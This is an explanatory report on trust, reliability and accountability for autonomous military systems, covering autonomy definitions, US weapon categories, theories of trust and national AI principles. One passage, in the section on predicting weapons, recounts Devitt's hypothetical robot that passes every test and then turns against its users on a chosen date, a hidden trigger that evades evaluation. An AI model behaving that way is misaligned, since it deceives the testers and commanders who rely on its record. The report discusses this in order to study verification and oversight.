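# Trusted Autonomous Systems in Defence: Trust, Reliability and Accountability

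## What is a trusted autonomous system, and who studies it?

Defence researchers call a robot or AI system a "trusted autonomous system" if it can act without step-by-step human direction and a commander can justifiably rely on it. In Australia, for example, the company Thales led a project to clear sea mines with teams of underwater vehicles and uncrewed vessels. The aim, according to Defence Connect, was to prepare the water for an amphibious landing more quickly and to keep people out of the minefield. If the vehicles report that a lane to the beach is clear, the commander of the landing has to decide whether to send boats down it without having watched the search. A second search by hand would lose the time that the vehicles saved.

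Whether the commander should send the vehicles depends on how well they find mines in water like this, but whether the commander will send them depends as much on training, temperament and past experience as on evidence. If a boat then strikes a mine in a lane reported clear, someone has to answer for it, perhaps the officer who gave the order, the officials who bought the vehicles or the firm that built them. Research on trusted autonomous systems deals with all of these problems, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

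### Automation and autonomy

A mine-hunting vehicle that follows a fixed track and stops at the end is automated. One that detects a gap in its coverage, plans a new track and goes back has some autonomy. This distinction follows the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US defense secretary independent advice. According to the board, a system whose rules permit no deviation is only automated, while an autonomous system must be able to develop different courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The board also treated autonomy as something people grant by delegating a decision within set boundaries.

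Other definitions are looser or stricter. Four years earlier, in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a different task force had defined autonomy as any capability that lets an action be automatic or, within programmed limits, self-governing. An autopilot that holds a heading meets that definition but not the later one. Bornstein (2015) used the looser wording in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* to introduce the Pentagon's research plans. Britain's Ministry of Defence has a stricter definition than either. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, reports that it requires a system to understand a commander's high-level intent and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Two officials who cite the number of autonomous systems in service may therefore be counting quite different things.

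Krause sees autonomy as a matter of degree, which varies with the relationship between operator and machine, the kinds of decision that people hand over, and the machine's maturity. The Pentagon paid for many studies that turned this into a scale, but the 2012 task force advised dropping such scales, partly because a single system can sit at several levels at once. The mine-hunting vehicle, for example, might steer entirely by itself while a sailor confirms every suspected mine. The task force also objected that the scales drew designers' attention to the computer, when the outcome depends on how computer and operator divide the work. It wanted programmes to record who does what in each phase of a mission, which also seems more useful for a commander to know.

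### The US categories of weapon

For weapons, the US military uses narrower terms, based on who picks the target. The definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy usually known as Directive 3000.09.

Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, arguably meets this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

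An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can also choose and attack targets without human approval, but it is designed so that an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Its standard use is defending a ship or a base against a barrage that arrives too fast for a person to approve each shot.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The system may still handle tasks such as tracking, deciding when to fire and homing in. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that waits in the air for a target and then flies into it (a loitering munition), were semi-autonomous. An operator piloted the drone and chose the target, and the drone could finish the pursuit even if the radio link failed.

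The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon refers to what the weapon is *intended* to do, so the same drone can change category when its owner changes the rules for using it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as systems that an operator supervises and can interrupt. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which, as Just Security notes, makes the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator carries out its strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that the drone had attacked convoys and retreating troops with no link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this, and an outsider can hardly tell from the wreckage alone which account is right.

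The phrase "specific target group" is also unclear. The department says it can mean a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. This doesn't settle what happens when the group changes after the operator has chosen it. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets, and therefore whether the commander is accountable for a mistake.

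Some analysts want to widen the category. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once increasingly makes the lethal decision, and should count as an autonomous weapon. They have a point, because the definition depends on selecting and engaging targets. But they also write that such software will soon act without a person in the loop, which concedes that in most cases an operator still selects the targets. For now, their argument is strongest as a warning that software can make approvals so fast and so numerous that the operator's choice becomes a formality.

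None of these categories covers unarmed robots, which made up most military robots at least until the war in Ukraine. The Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that US forces had used most of their early unmanned systems for surveillance and to deal with roadside bombs. Four years later it counted ninety countries that operated unmanned aircraft, but only thirty armed programmes in existence or development. The Pentagon excludes unarmed platforms from Directive 3000.09, so they do not need the special approval it requires. They still raise the problem of trust, because if one of the mine-hunting vehicles wrongly reports that an area is clear, a landing craft could hit a mine and sink.

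### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when the outcome is uncertain and failure would have bad consequences, though theorists disagree about what that willingness consists of. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make relying on the machine justified, whether or not anyone does. One can easily exist without the other. A crew may refuse to use a vehicle that finds nearly every mine, or be persuaded by a convincing display to depend on one that misses a third of them. Assurance should help people match their trust to the system's trustworthiness. It means justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system has the properties claimed for it. The evidence might be trial results from similar water or an analysis of how the sonar fails.

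More trust is therefore not always better. Krause quotes a senior US Navy commander who warned in 2019 against trusting such systems too much. A navy needs calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do in the current situation, and that situation can change during a mission. For this reason, the Defense Science Board asked in 2016 that designers make systems trustworthy for their intended missions before they leave the factory, and that people be able to tell whether a deployed system is still working within the limits of its competence. If silt has blocked a vehicle's sonar, for example, the commander needs to know, because a report of "no mines found" is then very weak evidence that the area is clear.

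### How the research area formed

The Pentagon asked the board's 2012 task force how to use autonomy "more aggressively". The task force found that proven functions, such as automatic take-off and landing, were going unused, partly because operators did not trust systems to work as intended. It attributed part of the problem to misperception, since the word "autonomy" made some military leaders think of computers taking uncontrolled action.

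The task force's own findings suggest that operators had better reasons than that for hesitating to rely on the equipment. The services had rushed unmanned systems to war zones with too little training and support, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. The autonomous functions then in the field had not gone through the formal test process, and many designs were brittle, meaning that they worked only in the conditions their designers expected. The task force also linked new kinds of failure to deaths from friendly fire, citing a study of the Patriot air-defence missile after the 2003 Iraq war. It recommended new testing methods and training that would "explicitly build trust", but such training helps only if the equipment is trustworthy.

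The 2016 study kept the goal of faster adoption and called trust "core" to it, but it distinguished trust from trustworthiness more carefully and gave a chapter to the two together. Several of the barriers it listed are features of the machines. They may use different sensors from their human teammates and reason differently. They may not detect that they have left the conditions they were designed for. Those that learn from experience change after testing, so the tests they passed no longer cover how they behave. Other barriers arise between person and machine. The board's example was the airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was acting to abort the landing. The study also explained why commercial success would not carry over to war. A warehouse owner can arrange the building to suit the robots and leave the hard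 cases to staff, and no one is trying to deceive the machines, whereas an army usually has none of these advantages.

Australia founded a research centre on much the same reasoning. In July 2017 its minister for defence industry, Christopher Pyne, launched the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems, arguing that robots from mines and factories work in controlled settings and do not suit the uncertain ones in which armed forces operate (GovTech Review, *Trusted autonomous systems developed for Defence*, 2017). That December, the government's defence science agency, DST Group (2017), announced the centre's first projects and its home in Queensland. Australian Defence Magazine listed the founding members as BAE Systems Australia, the weapons firm DefendTex, RMIT University and the Department of Defence.

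The federal government promised the centre up to A$50 million over seven years, and Queensland matched that with A$50 million in cash and services, according to DST Group's *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*. Companies led every project and generally kept the intellectual property, while the defence department received a free licence to use it for research. This arrangement was designed to move products from universities into industry. Thales, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin led the first three projects, at sea, on land and in the air respectively.

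The centre told Defence Connect that it had delivered 23 projects by about 2024. Besides the mine-clearing vehicles, they included an old patrol boat converted to run without a crew, ground vehicles that work as a group, an AI system that interprets images for decision-makers, and software that allocates radio frequencies on a crowded battlefield. Glen Schafer, the chief executive, also said that there were no established, suitable requirements for showing that such systems were safe and reliable, a problem the founders had not made central to their plan. The centre responded with a toolkit for identifying legal and ethical risks in military AI, a code of practice for autonomous vessels, and an online guide for operators. These may well outlast the hardware, and Schafer was already calling them part of the centre's "legacy". He hoped that the centre could "continue to play a role". By then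 it had dropped the reference to defence from its name, and a Queensland Government directory of research bodies listed it as *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*. Its original seven-year term ended around the end of 2024, though the programme's rules allowed one extension of up to three years.

Larger organisations work on parts of the same problem. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran a programme on explainable AI, meant to show users why a system had acted as it did and when they could rely on it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory studies how pilots and operators come to trust automation, and helped to develop the system that takes control of a fighter jet when it is about to hit the ground. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the defence ministry, and its experts helped to plan the Australian centre. NATO's Science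 and Technology Organization brings scientists from member states together for joint studies, including some on teams of people and autonomous machines. Britain also has a £33 million civilian programme called *Trustworthy* Autonomous Systems, which Krause describes as seeking systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice".

### Why the problem became pressing

In 2016 the Defense Science Board wrote that the vast majority of the Pentagon's unmanned systems were remotely operated. The war in Ukraine has shown the weakness of remote operation. Drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, CSIS reported in 2026, and nearly all of them depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. A drone that can recognise its target and steer itself does not need the link for the last stretch of its flight, and such functions are already routine in the war.

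Russia has gone further with the V2U, a loitering munition it deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. The extent of its autonomy is uncertain. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has fielded full autonomy, though Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The cautious reading is that the capability exists in some form, but its error rate is unknown outside Russia and may be unknown to Russia too.

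The US government has reacted quickly. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and by December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Bondar and Mande want the United States to begin experimenting in its own exercises at once, because Russia learns from every engagement. Exercises would at least let operators see a system fail before their lives depend on it. The troops who received the first unmanned systems in Iraq and Afghanistan often did not have that chance.

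## What does it mean to trust a machine in war?

Defence researchers borrowed their ideas of trust from computer security, the study of how people use machines, and research on organisations, which use the word differently. An official who calls a mine-hunting vehicle "trusted" may mean that its failure would be a disaster, that its crew has confidence in it, or that this confidence is justified.

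### Trust as exposure

In the 1980s the Pentagon wanted computers that could store secrets at several classification levels without showing them to users who lacked clearance. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), issued criteria for rating such computers in 1983 and updated them in 1985, according to Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. The central concept of the document, usually called the Orange Book, was the "trusted computing base", meaning all the hardware and software that enforce the rules about who may see what.

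The NSA defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy. A trustworthy component is one that won't fail. A clerk who has access to military codes and secretly sells them is therefore trusted but not trustworthy. Because each trusted component is a risk, engineers want as few of them as possible. For its higher grades, the Orange Book required designers to keep the trusted part simple and remove anything not needed for protection. A British military definition used "trusted" only for elements whose soundness nobody can confirm by watching them run.

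The Orange Book also called whole computers "trusted", and in that use the word did imply merit, because a computer had to pass an evaluation to earn its grade. For a C1 rating, testers looked for obvious ways around the protections. For B1, a team that understood the implementation also had to study the design documents and the code. For A1, the developers had to write a formal specification and show that the code corresponded to it. So even in computer security, the field with the clearest definition, "trusted" could mean either that something was dangerous if it failed or that it had been officially examined.

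The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) described the scheme as "only an interim stage". The Pentagon cancelled it in 2002, and an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced it. The original scheme would have been hard to extend to autonomous vehicles, because engineers can check a program against the rule that no user without clearance may read a file, but nobody can write "find every mine" as a rule of that kind. The part of the approach that still applies is working out which components could cause a disaster if they failed, before arguing about how good they are.

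### Trust as a state of mind

Researchers in human factors, who study how people use equipment, treat trust as something the operator has. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Work on human-robot teams still cites their paper; *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) is one example. Both conditions are necessary for trust to matter. A commander who could see for themselves every mine on a chart would face no uncertainty, and one with no boats to send would not be vulnerable, so neither would need to trust the vehicle that drew the chart.

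Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is an act, and Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, points out that people often rely on things they don't trust. Her example is users of online services, who accept the privacy policy knowing that the company may share their data. This kind of reliance is even more common in armed forces, because an officer can order a sailor to use an autonomous vehicle. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that a crew trusts its equipment.

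Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They argued that people base this willingness on the other party's ability, integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles) and benevolence (whether it wishes them well). *How much trust is enough?*, a short guide on a military ethics website, uses a similar 1998 definition by Rousseau and colleagues: an intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about another's "intentions or behaviour". Expectations about a colleague's intentions and behaviour usually go together, but one can have expectations about a machine's behaviour without having any about its intentions, since it is doubtful that a machine has intentions at all.

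Ability applies readily to machines, because a mine-hunting vehicle has a detection rate just as a diver does. But the vehicle cannot care about the landing party or hold principles. Anyone who applies the organisational theory to a robot therefore has to drop benevolence and integrity, find some substitute for them in the machine, or look for them in the people who built it.

### What defence researchers made of these ideas

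In *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016) suspected that a lack of trust was the main obstacle to autonomy. They used "trusted autonomy" to name the science and engineering that would remove this obstacle. In their account, trust develops through seven factors, each of which depends on those before it: reliability, privacy, security, safety, complexity, risk and free will. Reliability comes first because it is risky to trust an agent that performs erratically, even if it keeps secrets.

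The last factors fit military life awkwardly. Abbass and colleagues define free will as deciding to trust without being forced to by an outside party. By that definition, a sailor who uses the vehicle under orders does not fully trust it, however confident the sailor is. They also write that people trust more as a task becomes more complex, because people delegate to escape the complexity. Here they seem to confuse needing help with trusting the helper. An overloaded staff officer may accept a computer's advice because there is no time to do anything else.

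Their more original suggestion was that trust should run in both directions. A machine would have to confirm that it is dealing with the right person, estimate what that person intends, and judge how far to rely on them in the circumstances. This is a practical concern in war because an enemy could capture a control station and start issuing orders.

Abbass and colleagues also reviewed attempts to turn trust into a number. An early model by Stephen Marsh used a scale from −1 to just below 1. Total distrust was −1, while 0 meant that one agent had too little information about another, or was indifferent to it. Marsh left out 1 because he thought that blind trust involves no reasoning and so isn't trust. Later models are Bayesian, meaning that they update a probability as evidence arrives. They assume that an agent has some hidden probability B of doing what it should, and they define trust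 as the expected value of B given its record so far. If every value of B seemed equally likely at the start, then after *s* successes and *f* failures

trust = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

A vehicle that found 97 of 100 dummy mines would score 98/102, or about 0.96. The formula summarises a track record well, but it assumes that B stays the same across trials. If the vehicle moves to different water, B may change and the 0.96 may no longer apply.

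Devitt's chapter appeared in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, a 2018 book that Abbass helped to edit. She adds that the score a machine needs depends on what is at stake. She suggests that one might want 0.99 from a brain surgeon but settle for 0.65 from a checkout clerk. The same software can therefore be good enough for one job and unacceptable in another. A robot that drops one in ten of the things it picks up is tolerable for handling peppers on a farm, but not for rescuing children.

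Devitt takes a model of trust from management research that has two parts, competence and integrity. Philosophers traditionally hold that reliability is necessary for trust but not sufficient. People rely on a shelf to hold books, for example, but it would be odd to feel betrayed when it collapses. Devitt responds by looking for integrity mostly in the people behind the machine. No single operator can vouch for every part of a complex system, so she proposes that people judge it through groups they already have reason to trust, including the regulators, the firms that build it and the staff who run it.

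Trust based on reputation is similar to the trust people have in airliners, and it suits those who will never see the machine at work. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) notes that defence forces want the public to trust them, allies to have confidence in each other's technology, and personnel to be willing to use it. Devitt acknowledges that a good reputation is little guide to a radically new product. For example, a firm with a good record in sonar may have no record with vehicles that plan their own searches.

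Her definition of trustworthiness is less helpful. She calls it a property that "engenders trust" in others, which would make a persuasive machine trustworthy even if it worked badly. Later in the chapter she worries about a machine clever enough to manufacture people's trust, so she evidently needs a stricter definition, under which a machine is trustworthy only if people are justified in relying on it.

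Devitt also proposes that trust rises with competence until a machine is about as good as a person, and then falls as it becomes too good to understand. Her example is AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 played a very strong move that the Go champion Lee Sedol could not make sense of. She argues that if a similar program commanded a platoon and sent soldiers somewhere that seemed pointlessly dangerous, they ought not to trust it, even if it had proved more competent than human commanders. This is plausible as a prediction about soldiers, though Devitt says it still needs testing, but it is doubtful as advice. If there were good evidence that the program was more competent in situations like theirs, refusing to follow it would lead to more deaths. Her case is stronger when the soldiers cannot tell a brilliant order from a malfunction, which would often be true in practice.

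### Predicting a weapon and understanding it

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) make the best-known argument that tests cannot deliver the trust soldiers need. They have in mind more capable weapons than the US definition of an autonomous weapon system requires. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, describe machines that also adapt when the context changes and plan beyond the immediate goal.

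Roff and Danks distinguish thin trust from thick trust. Thin trust is confidence about what something will do, based on its predictability and reliability, and it holds only in familiar conditions. Thick trust comes from understanding the values, beliefs and dispositions that explain why someone acts, and it allows people to rely on each other in unfamiliar situations. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because training can't rehearse everything that happens in battle.

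An autonomous weapon of this kind fits neither relationship. It may do something new even in a familiar setting, so soldiers cannot easily predict it. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so they cannot work out its reasons as they would a comrade's. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy means less trust. Planning alone can make a weapon act in surprising ways, and learning in the field makes the problem worse.

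In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks describes someone ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will count as hostile. Suppose the robot has cleared a hundred rooms correctly in trials. Many rules for recognising an enemy could have produced those successes, and some would fail in the next room, perhaps because a civilian there is holding a drill.

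Devitt takes the same worry to its limit with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Devitt imagines a robot that similarly passes hundreds of live tests and thousands of simulations, then turns against its users on a date its makers chose. A system could also pass its tests and fail later without anyone intending it. If every dummy mine in the trials had the same smooth casing, the vehicle might have learned to find smooth casings, and nobody would know until it encountered a rough one.

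However, the contrast with human comrades is less sharp than Roff and Danks make it. Soldiers also learn a comrade's values from behaviour, by watching what that person does in training and in barracks. They can infer more from this than from a machine's behaviour because the comrade is human and shares most of their motives. But the similarity suggests that better tests could close some of the gap. For example, testers could put a weapon in situations where its goals conflict and record which goal it prioritises. Lyons, Clark and colleagues, in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, want verification to include scenario-based training, along with information about a system's goals, its awareness of context and the limits of its task. Roff and Danks's argument is therefore most convincing against ordinary acceptance tests, which only score results.

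The remedies Roff and Danks propose are mostly ways of getting to know the machine. An army could give each weapon a specialist handler, as it does with dogs. It could train the weapon with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or it could change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands the machine and its uses. Roff and Danks think an army might need all three.

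### Is justified reliance enough?

One view is that a commander can trust a weapon without knowing its values, given good evidence that it will work in the conditions where it will be used. Soldiers have trusted their lives to parachutes on that basis for a century. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines trust in roughly this way, as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its defined tasks. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay in Technology and Society by a former US Navy fighter pilot, presents the choice in its title as one between meaningful human control and "meaningful human certification".

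Devitt may offer the best argument for this position, although she makes it for another purpose. A rescue dog can dig someone out of an avalanche even if it has never seen one before. She calls this kind of adaptability a higher order of reliability. If she is right, testers can measure how well a machine copes with novelty by putting it in many situations that its designers did not foresee. If it handled nearly all of them, testers would have some reason to expect it to handle the next one, without needing to ask about its values.

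Relying on test results works if the next situation resembles a random draw from the ones tested, but in war the enemy chooses the situation. Danks notes in the interview that a few pieces of tape can make a driverless car's software read a stop sign as a speed limit, and he expects adversaries to work hard at such tricks. A 96 percent success rate over a thousand varied trials offers little reassurance if the enemy can find and repeat the conditions behind the other 4 percent. People can be deceived too, but a soldier who understands what a comrade is trying to do can often guess what would fool that comrade.

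Justified reliance is therefore enough when the commander can limit the conditions, but it may not be enough on long missions among enemies who adapt. Much also depends on the machine's freedom. Krause uses a distinction from earlier work on autonomy between self-sufficiency, how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness, how free it is to decide for itself. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle encourages people to trust it too much, while giving it too little wastes its ability. An army that matched a machine's freedom to its tested ability would have fewer of the machine's decisions to explain, and so would need less insight into its reasons.

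*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 studies of autonomous weapons and treats trust in them as binary. Someone who sees the weapon as a tool needs only reliability and predictability, while someone who sees it as a moral agent will demand more. Roff and Danks reject both descriptions. But a commander probably doesn't have to settle what the weapon is, since the decision to launch depends on how well its past behaviour predicts what it will do on the coming mission.

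McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that AI developers talk about trust and accept some uncertainty about what a system will do, whereas legal discussions are about control, meaning whether responsible people can reliably guide the system. Trust and control are partly substitutes, because a commander who can stop a weapon at any moment has less need to trust it. But Danks warns that an enemy will try to use any off switch, and he prefers a firm human decision before the mission starts. After that decision, the commander may be unable to recall the weapon and would have to rely on trust alone.

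Danks also argues that Western armed forces have a strong reason to avoid weapons they don't trust, since the person who deploys one will be held responsible for its failures. This reason is weaker where people are less likely to be held accountable. Russia's use of the V2U drone, despite its uncertain error rate, suggests that an army under enough pressure will rely on a weapon with little thin trust and no thick trust.

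### One vehicle, several verdicts

Suppose a mine-hunting vehicle finds 97 of 100 dummy mines in trials off a sandy coast. Its maker reports the results honestly, and the crew who watched the trials are happy to follow the vehicle's advice. The navy then sends it into a muddy estuary, where it chooses its own search pattern and reports a lane clear. The commander has no time for a second search. The theories apply just as well to this vehicle, although it isn't a weapon.

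| Idea of trust | Verdict on the vehicle in the estuary |
|---|---|
| Computer security | Trusted, because boats may sink if it is wrong. It would be just as trusted if it had found only 50 mines. |
| Lee and See | Trusted, because the crew expects it to help. Their confidence might still be misplaced. |
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Partly worth trusting. It has shown ability over sand, but has no integrity or benevolence of its own. |
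| Bayesian model in Abbass and colleagues | 0.96, if mud makes no difference. |
| Devitt | The maker's honesty counts in its favour. Whether 0.96 is enough depends on the stakes, and a landing needs more than a routine survey. |
| Roff and Danks, thin trust | Justified off the sandy coast, but not yet here. |
| Roff and Danks, thick trust | Not justified, because nobody knows why it chose that pattern or what it takes to be a mine. |

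A security engineer or a psychologist could call the vehicle "trusted" however well or badly it works, so the first two verdicts don't help a navy decide whether to send the boats. The other verdicts are relevant to that decision, and according to most of them the trials on sand are not enough.

They differ more over what to do next. A security engineer would reduce the dependence on one machine, perhaps by sending a second vehicle with a different type of sonar. Under Devitt's approach, the navy would examine the maker's record and the regulator's, while Roff and Danks would want a handler who had worked with the vehicle for months and could tell when its search looked wrong. For this commander, the most useful step would probably have been a trial in a muddy estuary before the operation. It would have given thin trust in the right conditions, which is all a bounded task like this one needs.

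### How much US research mentioned trust

For CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) searched the Pentagon's science and technology budget for fiscal year 2020 to find out how much of its research dealt with trust. The budget described 2,312 pieces of research. Keyword searches identified 789 as related to autonomy and 287 as related to AI, with some overlap. The word "trust" appeared in 18 of the autonomy descriptions (about 2 percent) and 11 of the AI descriptions (about 4 percent).

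These figures are a rough indicator at best. The keywords for autonomy included "algorithm", "automatic" and "predictive", so the 789 probably include projects in which no operator has to decide whether to trust the system. The descriptions are also short, and a project could study trust without using the word. Konaev, Huang and Chahal conceded the following year that many descriptions used related words such as "assurance", "reliability" and "explainability", which the count left out. The count of projects on trust could also be too high, because a description can use the word without describing any research on it, as when DARPA wrote of machines as "trusted partners to human operators".

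Konaev, Huang and Chahal's 2021 explanation for the count was that trust is hard to measure, so defence researchers preferred to work on features of the machine and spoke of "building trust into the system". Strictly, engineers can only build in trustworthiness. Most studies of how people come to trust machines had used older automation in laboratories. Konaev and her colleagues wanted more research in realistic operations and with allied countries, whose troops might trust the same machine to different degrees. No one appears to have published a similar count for a later budget, so the figures describe the Pentagon's priorities in 2020 and may be badly out of date.

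## What qualities do official principles demand?

Since 2020, armed forces and their research agencies have published short lists of the qualities they want in military AI. One list often covers several of the problems that a mine-hunting vehicle raises. "Reliability" concerns whether the vehicle deserves trust, "understanding" partly concerns whether its crew can judge that, and "responsibility" concerns who is accountable if a boat is sunk.

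### Six documents

The US Department of Defense adopted the earliest of these lists in February 2020. Its advisers on the Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months developing the five principles, which apply in and out of combat, according to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. NATO's members agreed on six in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. Britain published five in 2022, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for its own staff, repeats them word for word.

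Australia's list comes from a 2021 technical report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, whose lead author was Devitt, the researcher who proposed judging machines partly by the people behind them. The report is research advice, not government policy. India's armed forces launched their framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI (ETAI), which the country's defence research agency developed, in 2024. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on military projects, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in 2025. The paper is not binding, but military developers in Europe have few other common rules because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence.

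| Document | Headings | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable | An explicit ability to switch systems off |
| NATO, 2021 | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation | Lawfulness is a principle in its own right |
| Australia, 2021 | Responsibility, governance, trust, law, traceability | Each heading is a question, such as "who is responsible for AI?" |
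| Britain, 2022 | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability | Staff must assess the effects on people |
| India, 2024 | Reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, privacy | A heading for privacy, but none for human responsibility |
| European Defence Agency, 2025 | Advice on developing trustworthy AI | Not a set of commitments |

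Britain's "human-centricity" principle has no close equivalent elsewhere. Project teams must identify everyone a system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess what it might do to them. The ministry distinguishes harmful effects from a weapon's intended effects, so the principle doesn't forbid attacks. But teams must show that the benefits of using AI outweigh the wider harm.

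### What a tester could check

The US principle of **reliability** calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. NATO's wording is almost the same. A tester can therefore start by checking how the system's documents define its uses. If a navy bought a vehicle simply "for mine clearance", no trial could show that it was reliable, because nobody had specified the waters it should work in or the mines it should clear.

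British systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The UK Ministry of Defence doesn't require every output to be predictable, and it acknowledges that AI will make some errors even in the conditions it was built for. Staff must set performance targets for the operating context and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that reflects how serious a failure would be. Where AI replaces people or older software, they must also consider the targets that applied before. If divers found 95 percent of the dummy mines in an estuary, for example, a tester could ask whether the vehicle replacing them does at least as well overall.

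**Traceability** means different things in different lists. The US principle covers development and calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" and design documents. The Australian report concerns how people record what the AI does. If the vehicle missed a mine, an Australian tester would look for a log showing the sonar image and the decision to ignore it. An American tester would look for training records showing whether the software had been trained on that type of mine, and an investigator would want both the log and the training records.

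Britain's closest principle is that relevant people must "appropriately" understand systems and their outputs. A tester could check this by examining those people, perhaps by asking operators to predict when the vehicle will fail. The ministry accepts that an individual decision by a machine-learning system may be impossible to explain, and writes that what matters is "effectiveness and performance". This is close to accepting what Roff and Danks call thin trust, if the testing is good enough.

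**Human responsibility** is harder to test by experiment because no instrument can measure the "appropriate levels of judgment and care" that the US principle requires. The British directive requires a statement of who is accountable for every agreed use of a system, and a new check if the use changes. It also requires named people for contributing factors such as the correctness of training data. A tester could therefore describe a failure to all the people named and ask who would answer for it. The project fails the test if the operator and the data manager each name the other.

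The **ability to disengage** is the easiest quality to test. Under the US principle, people or systems must be able to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, and NATO has a similar rule. Britain has no separate heading for this, but its responsibility principle requires "clearly defined means" of human control. A tester can send the stop command and time the response, then repeat the trial while jamming the signal. How the system stops also matters, because a drone that cuts its engine may fall on someone.

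The wording on **bias** mostly covers the effort made to reduce it. The US department promises "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", but it could take those steps and still field a biased system. Testers can check for bias more directly by comparing error rates. They could check whether a weapon's software mistakes civilians for fighters more often in one region than in another. They could also compare the vehicle's results on different kinds of mine and seabed. Some bias is deliberate, as when engineers tune a detector to raise false alarms rather than miss a mine. The British ministry still requires staff to deal with any harm that deliberate bias causes.

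### The White House's four qualities

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) introduced a different American standard in June 2026. It applies to military and intelligence agencies, and requires them to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to have four qualities:

- **Reliability** is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
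- **Robustness** is the ability to "maintain a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions".
- **Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to take corrective action when needed.

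Robustness is an important addition because the 2020 principle covered only performance within defined uses. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a robust system as one that handles inputs outside its intended design and responds "appropriately". A mine-hunting vehicle that stopped searching in unexpectedly thick silt and reported the problem could meet this definition, but the American definition would require it to keep finding mines to some extent. For a commander about to send boats through, a report that the search has failed is probably more useful than a search that continues badly.

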